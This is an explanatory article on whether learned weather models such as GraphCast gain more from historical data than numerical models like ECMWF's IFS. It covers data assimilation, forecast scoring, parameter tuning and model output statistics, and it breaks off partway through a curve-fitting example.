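# Why data-driven weather models can improve with more historical data while traditional numerical models gain little from it

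## What are the two kinds of weather model, and what is claimed about them?

Computer weather forecasting began in 1950, and for about seventy years nearly all of it used numerical weather prediction (NWP). In NWP, a program called a numerical weather model uses the laws of physics to calculate the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. Since about 2022, there has been a second kind, the learned weather model. This is a neural network, a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, which its makers fit to decades of past weather until it predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European states run jointly, now issues forecasts from both kinds. Its numerical model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). According to ECMWF's *Modelling and Prediction*, its learned model, the Artificial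 Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has run alongside the IFS since February 2025.

A numerical weather model starts from current conditions, and its main equations don't depend on records of past weather. A learned model gets almost everything it uses to forecast from those records. In December 2022, a team at Google DeepMind presented a learned model called GraphCast and argued that learned forecasting improves with more data while numerical forecasting does not. If that is right, it suggests that a new learned system will eventually outperform a mature numerical one, no matter how many years the older system has been tuned.

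### How a forecast starts

Both kinds of model need an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues report in *From space to forecast* that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments, with others from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys.

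Sixty million observations are far too few to fill the grid of the IFS. According to ECMWF's table, the grid has points about 9 kilometers apart and 137 levels from the ground up. DKRZ, the German climate computing center, counts 6,599,680 columns in a grid of that spacing, so the 137 levels contain about 900 million cells in total. Each cell needs a temperature, a humidity, a wind and more. Satellites measure radiation rather than temperature, so scientists have to infer the temperature from it.

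Forecasters estimate the current state of the atmosphere by correcting the model's most recent short forecast with new observations, a procedure called data assimilation. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* describes estimating the state at 12:00 by adjusting the six-hour forecast made at 06:00 with the 12:00 observations, allowing for the uncertainty in both. Suppose the short forecast gives 10 °C for a town, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 13 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. Weighting each value by one over the square of its error gives the forecast a weight of 0.25 and the thermometer a weight of 1, so the best estimate is 12.4 °C. ECMWF's method does something similar for the whole globe at once, using observations spread over time and keeping the result consistent with the laws of physics.

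An analysis is the best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment, and every forecast starts from one. A reanalysis is a set of analyses for past decades, all made with one fixed system. The standard one is ECMWF's ERA5, and its successor, ERA6, is in production. A reanalysis depends on a numerical model as well as measurements, because the model supplies the first guess at every step and fills in the places where nobody was observing.

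### The numerical model

A numerical model starts from the analysis and applies the laws of motion and the conservation of energy, air and water to each grid cell to calculate how fast wind, temperature, pressure and moisture are changing there. It uses those rates to update the values to a few minutes later, then repeats until it reaches the day being forecast.

Much of the weather is smaller than a cell. A thundercloud may be a few kilometers across, so a 9-kilometer grid cannot represent it properly. Modelers deal with this through parameterizations: simplified formulas that estimate the average effect of clouds, turbulence and similar processes from the cell-wide values. These formulas contain adjustable constants, such as the rate at which a rising cloud draws in the air around it. In symbols, if *x* is the state of the atmosphere, the model computes

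rate of change of *x* = *D*(*x*) + *P*(*x*; *c*)

where *D* is the physics that the grid can resolve, *P* the parameterizations and *c* their constants. Choosing *c* well removes some error. What remains even at the best choice is structural error, which exists because the formula has the wrong form. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call parameterization the leading source of structural uncertainty in these models.

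### The learned model

A learned model replaces the stepping equations with one fitted function:

*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *NN*(*x*(*t*); *θ*)

Here *NN* is the neural network, *θ* its adjustable numbers, and Δ*t* usually 6 to 24 hours instead of a few minutes. Training adjusts *θ* to bring the network's output as close as possible to what the atmosphere did next, over about 40 years of reanalysis. GraphCast takes in two states six hours apart, each with 227 values at 1,038,240 points around the globe, and predicts the state six hours later. By feeding each prediction back in as input, it produces a ten-day forecast in forty steps, which take under a minute on one specialized machine. ECMWF's numerical model takes around an hour on a supercomputer to make a ten-day forecast, on a finer grid.

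Nobody writes a cloud formula for such a network. Its training data contain only the large-scale state, so the network learns the average effect of clouds on that state and stores it in its parameters *θ*. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this implicit parameterization and credit it with much of the models' accuracy.

That accuracy surprised people. The older way to forecast from data alone was to search the archive for a day that looked like today and use what followed as the forecast. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, close matches are extremely rare, and one estimate put the record needed at 10^30 years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this estimate is misleading for neural networks, partly because a network fits a smooth function instead of searching for a matching day, and partly because it can apply what happened in one region to similar conditions in another.

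A learned model usually takes over only the last stage, the forecast itself. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, explains that AIFS starts each forecast from the analysis that the numerical system makes. Today's comparisons are therefore mostly between two ways of stepping the weather forward from a similar starting point.

### How forecasters score a forecast

Lead time is how far ahead a forecast looks. Medium-range forecasts have lead times of up to about 10 or 15 days, and most of the argument over GraphCast is about them.

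The usual measure of error is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Suppose a model forecasts 11, 23 and 23 °C for Oslo, Madrid and Rome, and the actual temperatures are 10, 24 and 18. The errors are 1, −1 and 5, and their squares are 1, 1 and 25, which average 9, so the RMSE is 3 degrees. The average size of the errors is only 2.3 degrees. Squaring gives the large error in Rome more weight, so RMSE favors cautious forecasts close to the average over bold ones that are sometimes badly wrong. ECMWF's definition for global scores also weights each point.

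An RMSE of 3 degrees means little by itself. Skill is accuracy relative to a reference, and *Forecast Verification*, a guide from the Australian research center CAWCR, lists persistence, the forecast that nothing will change, among the usual references. If today's temperatures in the three cities were 14, 20 and 22 °C, persistence would have missed by 4 degrees in each city, for an RMSE of 4. The model's RMSE is 25 percent lower, so it has skill relative to persistence. When researchers compare two kinds of model, they use one as the reference for the other.

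Forecasters can't tell from a single forecast how confident to be, so weather centers run an ensemble of many forecasts with slightly different starting states or model versions. ECMWF's ensemble has 51 members, according to its *Data assimilation*. One starts from the best available analysis, and the other 50 have small changes to the starting state and the model. If 20 of the 51 forecast rain for a town, the chance of rain is about 40 percent. The unaltered member, called the "ensemble control", is the successor to HRES, the single high-resolution forecast against which DeepMind tested GraphCast. ECMWF retired the HRES name in May 2026, according to its *Forecaster User Guide*, so older comparisons with HRES and newer ones with the ensemble control concern the same product.

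Every forecast eventually loses its skill because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in the starting state grow. The predictability limit is the lead time beyond which chaos makes any detailed forecast useless. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual estimate of two weeks to a 1966 report in which errors in an early global model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz added a more restrictive mechanism, the butterfly effect, in which errors grow fastest at the smallest scales and spread to larger ones, so each improvement in the starting state extends the forecast by less than the one before. Later studies raised the estimate only a little. One found that starting errors ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts outside the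 tropics to about 15 days. Simulations fine enough to represent thunderstorms gave about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

Vonich and Hakim themselves got much further with GraphCast, to about 33 days, but they used hindcasts, which are forecasts of weather that has already happened. They adjusted each starting state until the forecast matched the known outcome, which no forecaster can do in advance. The adjusted states cut GraphCast's squared error at ten days by 86 percent, but they cut error in Pangu-Weather, another learned model, by at most 21 percent, so a good part of the gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found no butterfly effect in learned models with the usual long time steps, so long-range skill in such a model is weak evidence about the real atmosphere. Two to three weeks remains the safer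 estimate of how far ahead either kind of model can forecast.

### Three wordings of one claim

Remi Lam and colleagues posted the first version of *GraphCast* on 24 December 2022 and a revision on 4 August 2023. The central claim changed in the revision and again in the final version, which *Science* published in December 2023 as *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues).

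| Version | On numerical models | On learned models |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint, December 2022 | scale well with computing power but not with data | improve with "bigger, higher quality, and more recent data" |
| Revised preprint, August 2023 | "cannot directly use historical weather data to improve the underlying model" | "can be trained directly from reanalysis data" |
| *Science*, December 2023 | "does not directly use historical weather data to improve the underlying model" | "trained directly from reanalysis data" |

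The 2022 wording is that a numerical model gains little from more data. "Cannot" is a claim of impossibility, which is much harder to defend. "Does not" describes current practice and leaves open the possibility of a numerical model that learns. In the body of the *Science* paper, Lam and colleagues are milder still, writing that exploiting the archive "is not straightforward" and that numerical models improve because experts devise better models, algorithms and approximations.

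The 2023 versions of the claim also depend heavily on the words "directly" and "underlying model". Forecasting centers routinely use past weather in ways that don't alter the model's equations. Data assimilation carries earlier observations forward into today's analysis. ECMWF also runs its current model over the past 20 or 30 years to establish what is normal in that model, so that forecasters can tell when a predicted storm is exceptional. A scientist who studies a run of bad forecasts and then rewrites the cloud formula does alter the equations, but this uses the data only indirectly. Read literally, the published claim is therefore narrow and hard to dispute. The broader claim, that numerical models gain little from historical data, is more interesting and needs evidence.

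### What has to be true for the newcomer to win

The argument that learned models must overtake numerical ones joins several claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

- Numerical models cannot learn from past weather. How far this is true depends on how much of their error lies in badly chosen constants, which past data could help to correct, and how much is structural.
- Progress in numerical models flattens. Lam and colleagues did not write this. They credit numerical prediction with accuracy that "has increased year after year". Support for the idea comes from elsewhere, for instance from the diminishing returns that Hassanzadeh and colleagues report for finer grids.
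- Learned models gain from more data. The archive grows by only one year per year, and after 40 years each new one adds 2.5 percent.
- Learned models gain from better data. A new reanalysis can improve every year of the record at once. But a numerical model makes the reanalysis, so progress in numerical modeling would then help its rival too.
- Learned models gain from newer data. DeepMind found that GraphCast did better on 2021 weather when its training ran up to the end of 2020 than when it stopped at 2017. The longer run was also three years bigger, so that test alone cannot separate newer from more.
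- Therefore the newcomer wins. This does not follow automatically from the rest. Numerical models still gain from computing power, the learned models' gains from data may shrink, and the predictability limit caps both. A system that improves faster overtakes only if its gains last long enough to close the gap. Lam and colleagues drew no such conclusion in any case: they wrote that GraphCast should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional methods, and in DeepMind's announcement Lam (2023), in *GraphCast*, described the two approaches as going "hand-in-hand".

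## How do numerical weather models get better, and has their progress slowed?

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) found that numerical forecasts had gained about one day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. It also found that skill had risen continuously for more than three decades. If that progress continues, a learned model has to improve faster than numerical models to overtake them, whereas if it has stopped, the learned model only has to keep improving.

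Bauer and colleagues scored forecast maps of the 500 hPa height, the altitude at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five kilometers up. These maps show the large highs and lows that steer the weather. The score, called the anomaly correlation, is calculated by subtracting the normal value for the date from both the forecast and the analysis, then measuring how well the resulting patterns match. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent. They call a forecast useful above 60 percent and highly accurate above 80.

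### Where the gains come from

More observations improve the starting state. Global models used about 10 million observations a day in 2015, and ECMWF now uses 60 million. Satellites made the biggest difference in the Southern Hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations. Forecasts there were clearly worse than in the north, but the gap closed after 1999, when centers learned to use satellite data properly.

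A bad forecast for Europe in February 2014 shows how much a gap in the observations can matter. Bauer and colleagues traced the six-day error back along an atmospheric wave to the tropical East Pacific, where wind measurements are scarce. When they reran the forecast while nudging that region toward what actually happened, about half of the error over Europe disappeared. The nudging used information from after the forecast began, so better wind measurements at the start would probably have helped less.

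Better data assimilation extracts more information from the same observations. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, which fits a short forecast to several hours of observations at once, took more than ten years to develop. ECMWF adopted it in 1997, and other major centers followed between 2000 and 2009. Smaller changes still improve forecasts. In November 2024, ECMWF upgraded the IFS to Cycle 49r1, the first version to use in its main atmospheric analysis the air temperatures that weather stations had long reported from two meters above the ground. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that this and several changes to the land-surface model cut the error of winter temperature forecasts in the Northern Hemisphere by 11 percent at one day ahead, but by only 2 percent at ten days.

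Parameterizations improve when scientists work out what is wrong with them. For example, showers in the IFS had long stayed where they formed, while real ones drift inland from the coast. In Cycle 50r1, the 2026 upgrade, ECMWF changed the formulas so that much of this rain passes to the part of the model where wind can carry it and dry air can evaporate it. Forecasts of rain over Europe and the United States then agreed better with radar.

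Ensembles have also become much better. In 2015, the 50 extra forecasts, or members, in ECMWF's ensemble ran on grids of 30 to 60 kilometers. Since 2023 they have run on a 9-kilometer grid. More members give better estimates of unlikely outcomes, but the members have to differ by the right amount. Cycle 49r1 introduced a new way of varying the parameterizations from member to member. It helped cut the error of winter wind forecasts by 12 percent one day ahead and 6 percent ten days ahead, but some members produced rather extreme weather, and ECMWF expects to reduce the variations.

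Bauer and colleagues say it is difficult to divide the credit among these sources because each one helps the others. A better model makes a better first guess, which lets the assimilation use observations it would otherwise have rejected, and the improved analysis then improves the next forecast.

### What a finer grid costs

Halving the horizontal spacing of a grid gives four times as many columns. The time step has to shrink by about half as well, because air crosses a smaller cell sooner. The computing therefore grows by 4 × 2 = 8, before anyone adds vertical levels. In general, the cost rises with the cube of the refinement:

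cost of new grid / cost of old grid ≈ (old spacing / new spacing)³

Two comparisons on the same model give an idea of what the extra computing buys.

| Change of grid | Computing, by the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 km to 9 km | about 30 times | Clearly better temperature at two days, about 1.5 km up; little difference in 500 hPa height at six days |
| 9 km to 4.4 km | about 9 times | Errors in temperature and wind near the ground a few percent smaller, up to five days ahead |
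| 9 km to 1 km | about 730 times | Not yet possible in daily forecasting |

Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) ran the 28-kilometer test in *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, starting both grids from the same analysis to isolate the effect of spacing. The 4.4-kilometer figures come from Haiden and colleagues' evaluation of daily runs that ECMWF makes for the European Union's Destination Earth program. Both results show that finer grids bring diminishing returns for large-scale weather several days ahead. Finer grids help more with features that coarse ones can't represent at all, such as the core of a tropical cyclone.

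A 1-kilometer grid could represent large thunderstorms, but Bauer and colleagues warn that the smaller plumes inside them may still need a parameterization, a formula that estimates the effects of processes too small for the grid. At intermediate spacings, the grid represents part of a storm and the formula has to supply the rest, which existing formulas were not designed to do.

For decades, computers improved fast enough to support these improvements. Bauer and colleagues estimated that computing power had grown about tenfold every five years since the 1980s, enough to halve the grid spacing every four and a half years if a center used all the growth for that. They didn't expect this pace to last, because electricity was becoming the constraint, and they guessed that a center like ECMWF could afford about 20 megawatts. ECMWF reduced the grid spacing of its main forecast from 16 kilometers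 in 2015 to 9 kilometers by 2018 and has kept it there. It used later computing power for its ensemble, since every center has to choose between a finer grid and more or better ensemble members.

Numerical models also benefit from hardware built for AI. Xinhua's *China's AI supercluster completes 10-day global forecast in under an hour* (2026) covers a September 2026 announcement by the Chinese company Sugon and a center of the China Meteorological Administration. They said that a numerical model called MCV had calculated a ten-day global forecast at 5-kilometer resolution within an hour on an AI supercluster. By the cube rule, that takes nearly six times as much computation as a 9-kilometer forecast. The announcement was about speed, not accuracy. Adding processors also brings smaller and smaller gains in speed, because neighboring cells have to exchange data at every step.

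### Telling progress from easy weather

Some years are easier to forecast than others, so a change in a center's errors from one year to the next may reflect the weather rather than its model. To account for this, ECMWF runs an old system alongside its current one. The old system is the 2016 version of the IFS that makes ERA5. ECMWF uses it to run ten-day forecasts from the ERA5 analyses, on a grid of about 30 kilometers, and scores them against the same weather as the current model's forecasts.

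Suppose the current model's five-day temperature error falls 10 percent, from 2.0 degrees one year to 1.8 the next. If the frozen system's error also fell 10 percent, from 2.5 to 2.25, the weather became easier to forecast and the model did not improve, because its error was 20 percent lower than the frozen system's in both years. If the frozen system's error had stayed at 2.5, the current model's advantage would have grown from 20 to 28 percent, which would be a real improvement in the model.

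Haiden and colleagues report that the average error in forecasts of a tropical cyclone's position three days ahead recently fell to just under 150 kilometers, the lowest ever. Relative to ERA5 forecasts, however, the error has been roughly flat for several years, so the record was partly due to an easy season. Scores for rain forecasts dropped from 2022, but scores for the ERA5 forecasts dropped too, which suggests the decline was at least partly due to weather that was harder to predict. Both have since recovered.

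The frozen system still takes in new observations of the kinds it can handle, so the comparison misses any gain that a better observing network gives both systems.

### Is there a plateau?

Haiden and colleagues see no clear recent improvement in one of ECMWF's main scores, the lead time at which the anomaly correlation of the single forecast falls below 80 percent. They attribute this to year-to-year variation and to the single forecast improving somewhat less than the ensemble. At a day per decade, a year's progress adds only 2.4 hours of lead time, which ordinary variation can easily hide.

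Progress looks better in scores that adjust for how predictable the weather was each year. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* charts the skill of the IFS relative to ERA5 from 2009 to 2025, and it rises steadily for wind, temperature, pressure and the 500 hPa height. The ensemble's five-day skill relative to ERA5 is the highest so far. In the Northern Hemisphere, the error of the six-day forecast reached its lowest value even though the weather had become harder to predict by one measure. Persistence forecasts, which assume the weather won't change, had become less accurate.

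The latest upgrade, Cycle 49r1, was also unusually good. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that it brought the largest gain in the ensemble's upper-air scores from a single upgrade since 2011. ECMWF's advisory committee made a weaker claim, calling it the largest gain since an upgrade several years earlier. Either way, the model does not appear to have stopped improving.

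Progress has been uneven across weather variables. Over 20 years, the share of ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors fell from about 7 percent to 3 percent. Cycle 49r1 improved rain forecasts by only 0.5 to 1 percent and barely improved forecasts of cloud cover and humidity near the ground. The committee said forecasts of heavy summer rain in Europe had been relatively stagnant for some time and were only now showing signs of improvement.

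Numerical models are still improving slowly and steadily, with an occasional large step. It is less clear whether they still gain a full day of forecast skill per decade, since none of the recent scores measures that directly.

The computing power needed for finer resolution is one of the things that could still slow the improvement of numerical models, as the 4.4-kilometer runs show. But Cycle 49r1 brought gains while the main forecast stayed at 9 kilometers, so better assimilation and better formulas can evidently make up for an unchanged grid, at least for a while.

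Numerical models' inability to learn directly from past weather is a poor explanation for a slowdown, because they had the same limitation in the decades when their useful forecast range grew by a day every ten years. It can explain why each improvement takes so much expert labor, since someone has to diagnose a fault, devise a better formula and test it. Training a learned model does some of that work automatically, which is a reason to expect learned models to improve faster, but numerical models can still keep improving.

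The predictability limit would eventually stop both kinds of model from improving, but it is probably still some way off for detailed forecasts. A forecast that is useful for ten days and gains a day per decade needs 50 years to reach 15 days, and longer if the butterfly effect shrinks each gain. Models may be much closer to the limit for small-scale weather such as thunderstorms than for larger events such as cold spells. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for severe weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and about a season for shifts in the global circulation.

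### The six-week forecast of October 2026

The 33-day result that Vonich and Hakim got from GraphCast depended on knowing the outcome in advance. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in October 2026, reports a result that doesn't have this problem. It uses probabilistic bias correction, a method that corrects the forecasts of an existing model, numerical or learned.

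The method first turns an ensemble into probabilities for five ranges, from unusually low to unusually high, each of which occurs a fifth of the time in the historical record. It then makes two versions of the forecast and averages them. One version adjusts the probabilities using the model's past errors for that place and time of year, and the other blends the forecast with recent weather and the historical average. The method uses past weather to improve a numerical forecast without changing the model's equations.

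Guan and colleagues' entry came first for temperature, pressure and rain in ECMWF's real-time competition in autumn 2025, beating the numerical models of six forecasting centers and the systems of 34 other teams. Because the forecasts were made before the weather happened, this is strong evidence that the method works.

The gains are small in absolute terms. A forecast that always gives the historical odds scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1. Correction doubled the average score of ECMWF's learned model for this range, but only from 0.03 to 0.06, so the corrected forecasts had about 6 percent less error than the historical odds. Lapointe (2026), in *Forget the 10-Day Forecast*, reports that the method improved flood forecasts by 76 to 92 percent, starting from scores of 0.04 to 0.06.

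The tests also stopped short of the "six weeks", because Guan and colleagues scored weekly averages only for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. Winn (2026) writes in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* that the forecasts are the first to beat historical averages in this range. But in Guan and colleagues' tests, ECMWF's numerical model already beat those averages for temperature and pressure after ECMWF's routine corrections.

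Judah Cohen, a climatologist at MIT who worked on the method, told Winn that he had never completely believed in Lorenz's two-week limit, because the atmosphere keeps returning to a few patterns. That limit applies to detailed forecasts, such as whether a storm will hit a particular city on a particular day. A slightly better estimate of the odds that a week will be warm doesn't require predicting the storm, and in 2015 Bauer and colleagues had already allowed for forecasts of large-scale patterns up to a month ahead. The result is therefore hardly the challenge to 50 years of chaos theory that Paul (2026) describes in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*.

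## What can a numerical weather model learn from past weather?

Archives of past weather have traditionally offered few direct ways to improve a forecast model, as Lam and colleagues wrote in the first version of *GraphCast*. Their later revision says "cannot", which is less accurate. Weather centers carry recent observations forward through data assimilation, test new versions of a model on past seasons, tune its constants, and use statistics to correct its output. Of these, testing and tuning change the model itself. But the tuning studies described below each used only a season or two of weather, and there are good reasons to doubt that 40 years would have helped much more.

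### Recent observations in the analysis

Data assimilation estimates the current state of the atmosphere and stores the result in the analysis. In the earlier example of a town's temperature, the short forecast supplied a fifth of the estimate. That forecast started from the previous analysis, which took a fifth of its value from an earlier forecast, and so on. If the weights stay the same at each six-hourly update, observations a day or more old supply only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent, of the new estimate.

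Where observations are sparse, the analysis retains more information from past observations because the forecast gets more weight there. It also retains this information for longer in deep soil and the ocean, which change slowly. But for most of the atmosphere, a center that has been assimilating observations for 40 years starts tomorrow's forecast from nearly the same analysis as one that began with the same model a few months ago.

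### Tests on past seasons

ECMWF compares each new version of the IFS with the old one on a scorecard and adopts it if the change helped. According to *GraphCast*, the scorecard covers around 27 variables and levels in daily forecasts up to ten days ahead. Scientists have to think of each change themselves. Testing on 40 seasons instead of two would show more reliably whether a change helped, but it wouldn't help scientists think of better changes.

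A correct change to a model can even do worse in testing. In a technical memorandum of December 2025, ECMWF describes an update to the part of the IFS that calculates how hills and mountains slow the wind. Scientists put in better elevation data and fixed a mistake that had made one coefficient almost five times too small. Errors in forecasts of wind and temperature near the ground then rose by as much as 3 percent over Asia and 1 percent over the Northern Hemisphere, which ECMWF considered too much for daily use. Years of tuning had adjusted the model's other constants to the old mistake, so fixing it made the forecasts worse.

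### Tuning the constants

Tuning uses past weather more directly. *Efficient Parameter Calibration of Numerical Weather Prediction Models* (2026) describes a workflow in which the center uses observations for both data assimilation and tuning. To tune the model, the center compares historical observations with the model's output and adjusts the constants *c* in the parameterizations *P*(*x*; *c*) to reduce the difference. The adjusted constants stay in the model and affect every later forecast.

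Scientists have traditionally tuned the constants in a numerical model by hand. They pick a few that seem relevant, try some values, wait for the results and try again. This is slow and tests only a few of the possible combinations.

Ollinaho, Bechtold and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter variations in prediction skill optimization at ECMWF*, used an algorithm to search for better values of four constants in the formulas for showers and thunderstorms, including the rates at which clouds draw in surrounding air and turn their water into rain. Twice a day from 12 May to 8 August 2011, they ran 50 forecasts, each with a different set of values. The algorithm gave more weight to the sets whose forecasts of the 500 hPa height had smaller errors after three and ten days, and it drew the next 50 sets from around the weighted average.

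After 8,850 forecasts, the average values had settled 4 to 8 percent above ECMWF's. ECMWF's values still lay within the 95 percent range of the tuned ones, so hand tuning had already come close to the algorithm's result. Tropical forecasts improved for several days ahead, but forecasts of the 100 hPa height, about 16 kilometers up, got worse all over the world. The algorithm did not score that level, and had improved the one it did score at its expense. Ollinaho and colleagues also tested the new values on the same three months they had used for tuning, which tends to make a result look better than it is. They concluded that the tuned model was not a serious candidate for daily forecasting.

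ECMWF's 2025 tool scores a model on many variables, heights and regions at once, which guards against that problem. ECMWF used it to repair the damage from the mountain update, by tuning five constants that control drag on the wind:

1. It ran 100 versions of the model with different values of the constants. Each made five-day forecasts from 86 dates, half in summer 2022 and half in the following winter.
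2. It fitted a statistical formula, called an emulator, that predicts the error for values nobody has tried yet and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. It ran 50 more versions, choosing values for which the emulator predicted a small error or was very uncertain. It then updated the emulator and repeated this step until it had 300 versions.

The search had essentially found the best values after 150 versions. With them, forecasts of the upper air were mostly as good as before the update, and forecasts of wind and temperature near the ground were better in most regions, although winds in the tropics were about 1 percent worse. The best version that ECMWF ran had a combined error only about 0.2 percent lower than the model from before the update, so tuning mainly restored the accuracy lost through the corrections.

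### A separate value for every place

A larger gain came from letting the constants vary from place to place. Arduini, Raoult and colleagues tuned seven constants that describe the land surface (*Improving forecast model parameters with data assimilation increments*, ECMWF newsletter, summer 2026). These control how much water plants and bare soil give off, how fast heat passes into the ground or snow, and how much sunlight the surface reflects. The IFS had previously used the same value for every plant of a given type, wherever it grew.

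The method learns from increments, the corrections that data assimilation makes to the short forecast. In the example of the town, the increment was +2.4 degrees. A single increment may be due to chance, but if the increments at one place are positive day after day, the model is probably too cold there.

The German weather service, DWD, developed the method and updates its constants with every new forecast. Arduini and colleagues chose not to do this, partly because the model would change slightly every day and because constants tuned to this week's weather don't suit hindcasts, which are forecasts of past years. Instead, they smoothed the increments in temperature and humidity over two and a half days and converted them into multipliers for the constants. If an increment multiplies a constant by 1.2, the opposite increment divides it by 1.2. They then took the median for each month, which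 produced fixed monthly maps of each constant.

For June to August 2024, the new maps improved the ensemble's five-day forecasts of temperature near the ground by about 10 percent in the tropics and 4 percent elsewhere. They also improved forecasts of the 500 hPa height, but barely changed forecasts of dew point, a measure of humidity, after the first day. In the heatwave of June 2026, when the standard IFS forecast temperatures up to 5 °C too low in northwestern France, the maps more than halved the average cold error over Europe. Arduini and colleagues don't say which months' increments went into the maps, so part of the 2024 gain may come from tuning and testing on the same summer. ECMWF plans to use the maps in the next version of the IFS.

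These gains are large for a model that experts have tuned for decades, and they suggest that tuning can still improve it. But short-range humidity forecasts got worse, probably because the IFS doesn't include irrigation in places such as India and Southeast Asia. Changing a constant can make the model's plants release water more easily, but it can't add the missing irrigation water.

### Correcting the forecast afterwards

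Statistics can also correct a forecast after the model has run. In 1968, the meteorologist Bob Glahn presented a method for this, later called model output statistics (MOS). Dallavalle (2020) traces its history in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*. The first regular product, which forecast the chance of rain in the eastern United States, appeared in 1969, and a version for all the contiguous states followed in 1972.

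For a given weather station, forecasters collect old forecasts from the model along with what the station actually measured, and fit an equation:

*Y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*X*ₖ

*Y* might be the day's highest temperature. The *X*s are values from the model's forecast, recent observations, and facts such as the time of year. The *a*s are the numbers that minimize the average squared error over the old cases. If the model is always 3 degrees too warm for a town in a narrow valley because its grid is too coarse to include the valley, the fit will subtract about 3 degrees.

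MOS stores what it learns in the *a*s, outside the model. This takes little computing and is safe, since a bad equation for one town can't spoil the forecast anywhere else. But the model keeps calculating with its own uncorrected values, so if it forecasts the wrong track for a storm, the equations can adjust the rain forecast for a town but can't correct the track. NOAA's *What is MOS?* lists the errors that MOS doesn't correct, including certain faults in the parameterizations and errors that depend on the weather situation.

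Glahn pointed out from the start that MOS needs a model that has changed little since forecasters collected the old cases. An upgrade changes the model's errors, so the old equations may correct errors that no longer exist. Dallavalle reports that the developers suspected this was already happening in the early equations for temperature and for snow and ice. When a center retires a model, the MOS equations based on it become useless. The National Weather Service planned to end the regional model NAM and its MOS equations on the same day in October 2026 (*Termination of the NAM, SREF, HREF, HiresW, and NAM MOS*, 2026).

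Centers get around this problem with hindcasts, in which they run the new model on past dates to see what errors it makes. But a ten-day forecast for every day of the past 20 years would take 7,300 runs, or about ten months if each took about an hour and they ran one after another. Centers therefore rerun only some of the dates, and have to do it again after major upgrades.

Gneiting (2005) later extended MOS to ensembles with a version that turns a set of forecasts into probabilities. Guan and colleagues used a similar method to correct forecasts several weeks ahead.

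### Why more past weather soon stops helping

The error of a numerical forecast has three main parts:

forecast error ≈ starting error + structural error + error in the constants

Starting error comes from mistakes in the analysis and grows with lead time. Better observations of today's weather reduce it, but observations from 1985 don't. Improving the grid or the formulas reduces structural error. Only the error in the constants shrinks directly as the record of past weather gets longer. These errors do affect one another, though. For example, Arduini and colleagues' better constants also improved the short forecasts that go into the next analysis.

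A simple rule from statistics shows how quickly the error in the constants shrinks. For an equation with *k* adjustable numbers, fitted to *n* independent cases, the extra squared error from not knowing the numbers exactly is about

*k* × (variance of the noise) / *n*

where the noise is whatever the equation can't explain. An early MOS equation might have had ten predictors and one constant, so *k* = 11. With 200 cases, the extra error is 11/200, or about 5.5 percent of the noise. With 2,000 cases it is about half a percent, and after that even an unlimited archive could improve the equation by no more than that half a percent.

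The same applies to a global model with a few tuned constants, because each forecast can be checked against observations from all over the world. Tuning more constants lets the data adjust more of the model, but it doesn't always help much. In *Calibrating the GAMIL3-1° climate model using a derivative-free optimization method*, tuning 10 constants of a climate model improved 24 of 34 important variables. Tuning 20 improved 25, and some structural errors appeared in the results. In *Simultaneous optimization of 20 key parameters* (2023), tuning 20 constants of a version of ECMWF's model at once improved the forecasts substantially. But the result depended on the starting values, so the algorithm still needed a good guess from an expert.

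Errors that cancel one another also limit what a numerical model can learn from past weather. Tuning finds the values that give the best forecasts, but these may be wrong values that hide other faults. In the mountain update, the old constants were good only in combination with the old mistake. More data would have determined those constants more precisely without bringing them closer to the physically correct values. ECMWF warns that cancellation can also happen between regions, because its combined score can hide a large loss in one hemisphere behind a large gain in the other. It says that difficulty in finding constants that suit every region points to structural errors.

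Each trial also takes a lot of computing. ECMWF ran 300 versions on 86 dates, or 25,800 five-day forecasts, to set five numbers. To keep the computing manageable, it used a 28-kilometer grid. By the cube rule, the same experiment at 9 kilometers would take about 30 times as much computing. Tuning on a coarse grid for use on a fine one is risky, because *Simultaneous optimization of 20 key parameters* found that tuned values carried over only partly between grids.

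### A line and a polynomial

Even with unlimited computing and no errors that cancel each other, a fixed formula would at some point stop improving with more data. For example, suppose the truth is *y* = *x*², with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each measurement of *y* includes random noise with variance 0.1. One forecaster fits a straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, and another fits a polynomial with ten terms, from a constant up to *x*⁹. The error is the average squared distance between the fitted curve and the true one.

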